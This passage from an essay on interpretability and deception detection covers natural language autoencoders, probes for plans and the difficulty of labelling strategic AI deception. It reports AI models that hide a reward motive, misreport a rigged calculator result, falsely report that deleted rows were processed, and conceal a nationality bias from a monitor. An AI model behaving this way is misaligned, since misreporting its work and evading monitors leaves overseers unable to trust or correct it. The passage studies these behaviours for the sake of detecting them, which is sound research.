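where R(z) is the reconstruction. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, ordinary English takes the place of an SAE's dictionary of features.

The quality measure is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average error of the reconstruction) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. The two models first train on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, which gives a fraction of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

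This objective doesn't require the English to be true, or even readable. The two models could in theory develop a code that only they can decode. To test for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also gave an NLA to an agent auditing the original model with the secret goal. The agent found the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing any training data, which agents could not reliably do with earlier tools. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions of the activations mentioned "known reward model biases". The NLA sometimes even named the Oxford study in response to general questions.

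This impressive result doesn't show that an NLA can find a goal no text has described. The NLA's training text didn't include the synthetic documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the model that had been trained on them, so it already had the vocabulary it needed. The layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The team also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which probably favoured the NLA.

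### When the decoder makes things up

NLA descriptions contain many false claims. One description, for a text about Korean history, named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often right than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. They advise reading the descriptions for themes. Reading for themes can reveal that a model is concerned with its grader, but a claim about what the model intends to do to the grader is a detail that may be wrong.

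These error rates also apply only to claims about the text, which people can check directly, unlike a claim that the model "wants" something. The reconstructor helps a little, because deleting true claims worsens the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to verify a single claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds that a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description tracks what the model is sensitive to.

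Turning an NLA into an oracle that answers questions made its made-up claims harder to spot. One oracle, when asked about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, gave an invented and unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 percentage points in either direction.

Decoders can confuse a topic with a state, just as a fixed library can. When the team used an NLA to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested, the NLA flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

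Newer versions may be more reliable. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, let NLAs use several layers and positions at once and reduced the number of false claims. Their tests included catching a model that silently fabricates something. They also found that long training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks, so better reconstruction does not reliably indicate a more useful NLA.

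Compute limits what decoders can monitor. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so running one on every token of a long session is impractical, whereas a probe needs only a dot product per activation. It would be sensible to use decoders to suggest what goal a model might have and then train a probe for it, although someone would still have to collect correct examples for the probe.

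### Intentions for the next few words

Researchers have better evidence for short-range intentions than for lasting goals, because they can soon see whether the model carries out a short-range intention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Anthropic researchers injected features for a different final word at that point in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time, often changing the rest of the line to fit.

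A label for "rabbit" would look like an ordinary topic label, but this feature is part of a plan because of where it is active and what it does there. Steering with the same features at other tokens had no effect on the rhyme. A list of active labels without their positions would not show that the feature is part of a plan.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 by editing an NLA's description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered with the difference. The new rhyme appeared only about half the time. They note that this steering might just promote the word "mouse" without changing a plan.

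A second experiment avoids that problem and resembles the test with the grader who likes poems. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description of one token, replacing the reward with a penalty. Steering with the difference between the two descriptions made the model give odd numbers more often, although the edit introduced no new number. One would expect this if the model was combining a belief about the reward with an aim of getting it. But the behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

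Timing can also help distinguish an intention from an afterthought. In another test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model told the user 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and hadn't planned to deceive. The absence of earlier references is weak evidence against a plan, though, since a decoder may miss one.

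Researchers can use probes to look for plans with less effort. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trains probes to predict properties of a model's whole answer, such as its length, from the activations for the prompt, before the model has written any of the answer. It counts successful predictions as evidence of planning. But a probe could succeed just by detecting what the prompt asks for, since a request for a haiku predicts a short answer whether or not the model has planned one. A stricter test would use prompts that the model answers differently across attempts, and record the activations after the first few words, when the attempts have begun to differ but the predicted property hasn't yet appeared.

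The same design would work for the data assistant that deleted two hundred rows. Researchers could collect many sessions in which it makes the same mistake, then admits it in some and gives a false report in others. They could train a probe on the activations from just before each report begins, using the finished reports to label which sessions ended in a false statement. Some false reports might be oversights rather than cover-ups, so researchers would have to separate the two before they could say the probe detects an intention to deceive.

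## Labelling intentions and deception across a training corpus

Researchers studying one data assistant's cover-ups could collect a few hundred sessions and debate the label for each. Steerling-8B learns its concepts from labelled training text, so a model like it would need labels for intentions and deception across 1.5 trillion tokens. Guide Labs could add these concepts to its list and train the Atlas annotator to detect them, and the computing would probably be affordable. But an annotator has only the text, so its labels would describe the writer or a character rather than the model, which is what a safety team wants to know about.

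### Same words, different states

Suppose researchers train a model to believe that the capital of France is Lyon, and it answers "Paris" to mislead a user. An ordinary model gives the same answer honestly. An annotator that sees only the question and answer must give both cases the same label, however capable it is. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider building such models, which might behave like normal ones in some contexts even though their computation is deceptive.

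A better annotator can only estimate the odds that a writer is lying more accurately. If 5% of the writers who would produce a passage are lying, the ideal annotator gives a probability of 5%. To do better, it needs information from outside the passage.

Another problem with pretraining text is that the model being trained didn't write it. When the model processes a scam email, the scammer is lying and the model is predicting the scammer's next word. A correct label of "deceptive" would therefore train a concept to be active when the model processes somebody else's deception. The concept might also be active during the model's own lies if the model reuses what it learned about human liars, as the research on personas suggests. But we can't tell from labels on the corpus whether it does.

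### Reflex, role-play or changed belief

Labels on a model's own answers are closer to what a safety team needs, but they are also uncertain. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have examples of strategic deception they can label with confidence, and they give three reasons.

One difficulty in labelling deception is that deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A scale borrowed from research on animals helps show the difference. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. Only the last kind of deception on the scale counts as strategic, as when a poker player bluffs in order to affect an opponent's beliefs.

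One could find out what the dog is doing by watching whether it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical. Smith and colleagues recommend similar experiments on models. In one earlier study, a model summarised loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't detect. The model could have been planning to conceal its bias, or it could just have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Researchers could test which explanation is right by changing what the model is told about the monitor. A corpus annotator can't run such a test because they have only a finished text.

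Role-play is another source of doubt. In one MASK benchmark scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security incident from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the President that everything was secure. MASK counts this as a lie because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. They asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use. All but the small Gemma model found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have made the models suspicious.

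In an early version of a Liars' Bench test, a user asked a question about viruses, said that the right answer would help to make a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter and then often explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. The benchmark's rule counted this as deception, but these explanations make an intent to deceive unlikely. The wrong letter may have been an attempt to refuse while keeping to the requested format.

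The remaining problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They then told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself. It nearly always identified as Gemini again after MASK prompts, but rarely did after being told plainly that it was Qwen. They conclude that the plain statement had changed the model's belief about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake.

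They considered whether Gemini was merely obeying its system prompt, and rejected this partly because "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same lasting effect. That comparison isn't decisive, because a request to stop role-playing applies naturally to a pretence but not to a plain statement of fact. An obedient model might therefore also drop the pretended identity and keep the stated one. The label "lie" would be doubtful under either explanation.

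These judgements are easier to make about animals, because researchers can usually guess what an animal wants and infer from its actions what it believes. With a language model, they are unsure of both. In an ordinary chat the model also only writes, so researchers have no other actions to compare with its words.

### Five partial remedies

Smith and colleagues examine five ways around these problems and find each one useful but incomplete.

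Researchers could ignore intent and label statements that the model believes are false, which are much easier to produce than examples of strategic deception. But a model can also say something false by reflex or in a story, and a prompt or further training may have changed what it believes. For example, a model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right. A detector for falsehoods would also miss deceptive answers that are literally true, like Bronston's reply about the Swiss bank account.

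Labels can also come from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it will hide something from the user, the label is fairly clear. The method works reasonably well for models that need to write out their plans, but it labels as honest any deception that the model doesn't write about. A probe trained on these labels could succeed just by detecting text about deceit. Testing the probe on unwritten deception would require labels from another source.

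Training a known belief into a model seems to provide a more reliable basis for labelling deception. Developers can do this with synthetic documents, as Anthropic did for its model with a secret goal, and then induce the model to deny the belief. However, they have to check that the model really acquired the belief. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which such training sometimes failed, especially for implausible facts. Developers usually check by questioning the model, but this no longer works if the model has also learned to conceal the belief. Some beliefs can be detected in other ways. For example, a model trained to believe that its user is a woman, and to hide this, may still adapt its answers to a woman. But training a model to lie more often may only teach it to give false answers by reflex.

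Studying agents at work helps because their actions can contradict their words, as when the data assistant deletes rows and reports that it processed them all. But in real tasks, such contradictions can have many innocent explanations, such as ambiguous instructions. In late 2025, Smith and colleagues also thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings.

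Smith and colleagues don't rule out that a detector trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones. They argue that nobody can confirm this without reliable examples of strategic deception, and a developer is unlikely to delay a release because of a detector that nobody has been able to check.

They also propose a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally good players compete at a game in which lying sometimes helps, and only one of them has the lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector provides useful information. The design has to prevent shortcuts, since in a game like Werewolf the detector could learn to recognise werewolves rather than lies. The test can show that a detector works, but it doesn't produce labels for training one.

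Even perfect labels might not be enough to find a single concept for deception. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a chess program's discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program often plays these attacks but may have no internal representation of them, because each one comes from its search for good moves. If a model's deceptions arose separately in this way, they would have no common state for that concept to represent.

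The argument is strongest against claims that a detector can catch a scheming model. A developer who only wants to flag answers that contradict what the model says elsewhere can accept much less certain labels. But all three problems apply to a library that is supposed to name the model's intentions.

### One deceptive chunk in ten thousand

Suppose a company settles for the easier task of labelling passages whose writers are deceiving someone. Deceptive passages may be rare, which makes false alarms a serious problem. If π is the share of chunks that are deceptive, r the share of those that the annotator catches, and f its false-alarm rate on the rest, then the share of its labels that are correct is

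precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The Atlas corpus has about 11 billion chunks. If 1 in 10,000 were deceptive, a rate assumed only for illustration, the corpus would contain 1.1 million deceptive chunks. An annotator that catches 95% of them and has a 1% false-alarm rate would correctly flag about 1.05 million chunks and wrongly flag about 110 million. The table repeats the calculation for higher shares. Its last column gives the false-alarm rate at which half the flagged chunks would be deceptive.

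| Assumed share of deceptive chunks | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | False-alarm rate for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 104.5 million | 108.9 million | 49% | 0.96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.45 million | 109.9 million | 8.7% | 0.095% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.05 million | 110.0 million | 0.94% | 0.0095% |

If 1 in 10,000 chunks were deceptive, more than 99% of the chunks labelled "deception" would be honest. A model trained on these labels would learn whatever the labelled chunks had in common. Many would probably be fraud reports, thrillers and security advice that quotes a scam, so the new concept would again represent a topic instead of deception.

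A larger model could check the flagged chunks, which would be only about 1% of the corpus. If it had the same error rates as the first model and made its mistakes independently, it would keep about 0.99 million correct labels and 1.1 million false ones, for a precision of 47%. But the mistakes wouldn't be independent, because a passage that quotes a scam email could easily mislead both models.

It would also be hard to show that an annotator had reached the required accuracy. At a false-alarm rate of 0.0095%, people would have to read about 105,000 honest chunks to find ten false alarms. They would also have to judge those chunks more reliably than the annotator did, from the same text.

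### What 150 tokens leave out

Splitting a page into chunks can also put the clues to a lie in different chunks, such as the deletion and the false report in the data assistant's log. *Essential-Web v1.0*, a labelled collection of web pages, averages about 1,000 tokens per page, so an average page would make about seven chunks of 150 tokens. If two clues fell at random among seven equal chunks, they would have a one in seven chance of being in the same chunk.

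Whole-page labels would solve this problem, and some annotators already process whole pages. But other evidence isn't on the page. For example, a false testimonial may contain nothing to suggest that its author never bought the product.

Labels for model transcripts can have the same gap. In another MASK scenario, an assistant works for a church with a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether the staff know of any rodents. The assistant admits that they do, but invents reassuring details, such as that the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary and that a professional pest control service is helping. MASK marked the answer as honest because it only checked whether the assistant denied that the staff knew. A language model that rated the whole transcript, including the system prompt, called it deceptive. Smith and colleagues found low agreement between the two kinds of label overall.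 The assistant's reply would fit into a single Atlas chunk, and there it would look like good customer service.

### What annotators have labelled at scale

Apart from Atlas, three projects show what kinds of labels people can already apply to very large corpora. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted web pages by topic and format. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) labelled a much larger collection. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) searched training text for discussion of AI, especially of AI systems behaving badly.

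| Project | Labels | Annotator for the full corpus | Tokens covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wettig and colleagues | 24 topics and 24 formats | two classifiers with 140 million parameters each | 200 billion |
| *Essential-Web v1.0* | 12 categories, including subject, page type and quality | a language model with 0.5 billion parameters | 24 trillion |
| Tice and colleagues | AI-related or not | a list of keywords | 550 billion |

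The first two projects used a large model to label a sample and then trained a small model to reproduce its labels. Wettig and colleagues trained their classifiers first on a million labels from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then on 80,000 from one with 405 billion parameters. On pages where the larger model was at least 75% confident, the classifiers matched its topic label 93.5% of the time and its format label 91.8% of the time. Those pages made up 86% of the total for topic and 79% for format.

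Format is closer to intention than topic is, because its definition includes a page's purpose. Its categories include tutorials, product pages and spam. When Wettig and colleagues withheld the web address, accuracy fell by 1.4 points for topics and 2.9 points for formats. Information from outside the text therefore helped more with identifying a page's purpose than its topic.

They also clustered whole pages with k-means, the method Atlas uses for tags. The clusters had a score of 0.46 with the topics but only 0.13 with the formats, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Using 576 clusters instead of 24 hardly changed this. Clustering by meaning mostly recovers topics, so a developer who wants labels for purposes or intentions probably has to define them in advance.

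For *Essential-Web v1.0*, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters labelled about 105 million pages. The small model, trained on a sample of these, then labelled all 23.6 billion pages in about 90,000 GPU-hours, or roughly a week on 512 GPUs. At the same speed, it would take about 5,600 GPU-hours to label a corpus the size of the Atlas one. The large model was about 50 times slower, so labelling that whole corpus with it would take about 280,000 GPU-hours.

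Essential AI measured quality by agreement with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, corrected for chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 80% of pages and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. On randomly chosen pages, the small model's average κ was about 0.71 and the large model's was about 0.74. These scores are somewhat inflated, because each annotator could give two labels per category and one match counted as agreement.

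The large model scored 0.88 on the broadest subject labels but only 0.52 on technical correctness, the lowest of its twelve scores. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, also had its lowest score on technical correctness, at 0.60. Judging whether a page's author is lying is harder than judging whether the page is correct, because a lie also depends on what the author believes.

A rare category can still be labelled well. Using the large model's labels, Essential AI kept only 0.5% of pages as mathematics and still recovered 98.0% of the pages from 42 websites known to be mathematical. Mathematics looks different from most other text, and the list of websites provided correct answers to test against. Deceptive text doesn't stand out in this way, and there is no comparable list for it. A developer could collect emails that victims reported as scams or statements that a court found fraudulent, but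 the collection would contain only deception that somebody had caught.

Tice and colleagues used the crudest annotator, a filter that flagged any document containing certain terms, such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", or combining a word like "robot" with a negative one like "deceives". They adjusted the list of terms until it caught all 230 relevant documents in a hand-labelled set of 529 while removing less than 10% of the training data. Because they tuned the list on those same documents, this result is weak evidence of how many relevant documents it missed elsewhere. The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text, including a news article about a public discussion of military ethics. They accept that the filter would be unsuitable for training a commercial model.

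Even this rough topic filter changed how models answered. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and asked them questions in which an AI had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. On questions based on articles about AI risk, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered text. Topic labels can therefore help influence what a model learns about how AI systems behave, even if they can't show what it intends in a given conversation. But the filter also removed a lot of ordinary technical text, so the missing stories about dangerous AI may not explain the whole difference.

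A larger improvement came from text that didn't need an annotator. The team had language models write documents about AI systems in difficult situations. It specified in advance whether the AI would choose the aligned action and explain why it rejected the alternative, so the character's intention was already known. When such documents made up about 1% of the training data, misaligned choices fell to 9%. On questions for which the team had written no matching documents, misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6%.

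The tests used simple choices between two options, and the models were too small to work as agents. The results still suggest that a developer who wants better behaviour can write new documents with known intentions instead of labelling existing ones. But a monitor needs labels for the model's own state, and these documents only describe the state of a character.

### Labels from an experiment

Researchers can avoid the same-text problem by labelling a model's answers according to how they obtained them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses such labels from Liars' Bench. A reply counts as a lie if the researchers instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The model's other answers rule out simple ignorance. Identical replies can receive different labels because the labels also depend on the instruction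 and these other answers.

The audit then runs each transcript through the model that wrote it and records the activations. These match the activations the model computed while writing, apart from small rounding differences.

Generating the answers takes little compute compared with labelling the corpus. Suppose researchers ask a model about 10,000 statements, ten times each under neutral conditions and once with an instruction to deceive. At 100 tokens per answer, the model generates 11 million tokens. The Atlas corpus is about 136,000 times as large. Generating a token takes more compute than labelling one, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.

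Designing the conditions takes more work, and researchers have to repeat that work for each model because models differ in the facts they have learned and in how they respond to the same prompt. The audit also tests its probes on three other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench. It has data on all three for Llama, two each for Mistral and Qwen, and one for Gemma.

Such labels can supervise a probe or a late stage of training, but not pretraining from the start, because an untrained model can't follow an instruction to lie. A late stage may be enough. Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After chat training, models given the documents late chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models given them throughout. That result is about behaviour, so it doesn't show that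 a model could learn a concept for its own lies so late.

Guide Labs could try this with Steerling-8B by labelling the model's own answers during the final stage of training. A concept for lying would then have to be active for a sentence in one context and inactive for the same sentence in another, which no topic label requires. But the labels would go out of date because each update might change what the model believes, so the company would have to regularly question the model again and replace the labels.

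Experimental labels can also be wrong, because a model that says something false may be responding by reflex, playing a role or acting on changed beliefs. Researchers can reduce these doubts by adding conditions, such as telling the model that role-play has ended or that its listener already knows the truth. But these labels depend on the researchers creating the reason to deceive, so they don't cover an aim that a model develops on its own during training.
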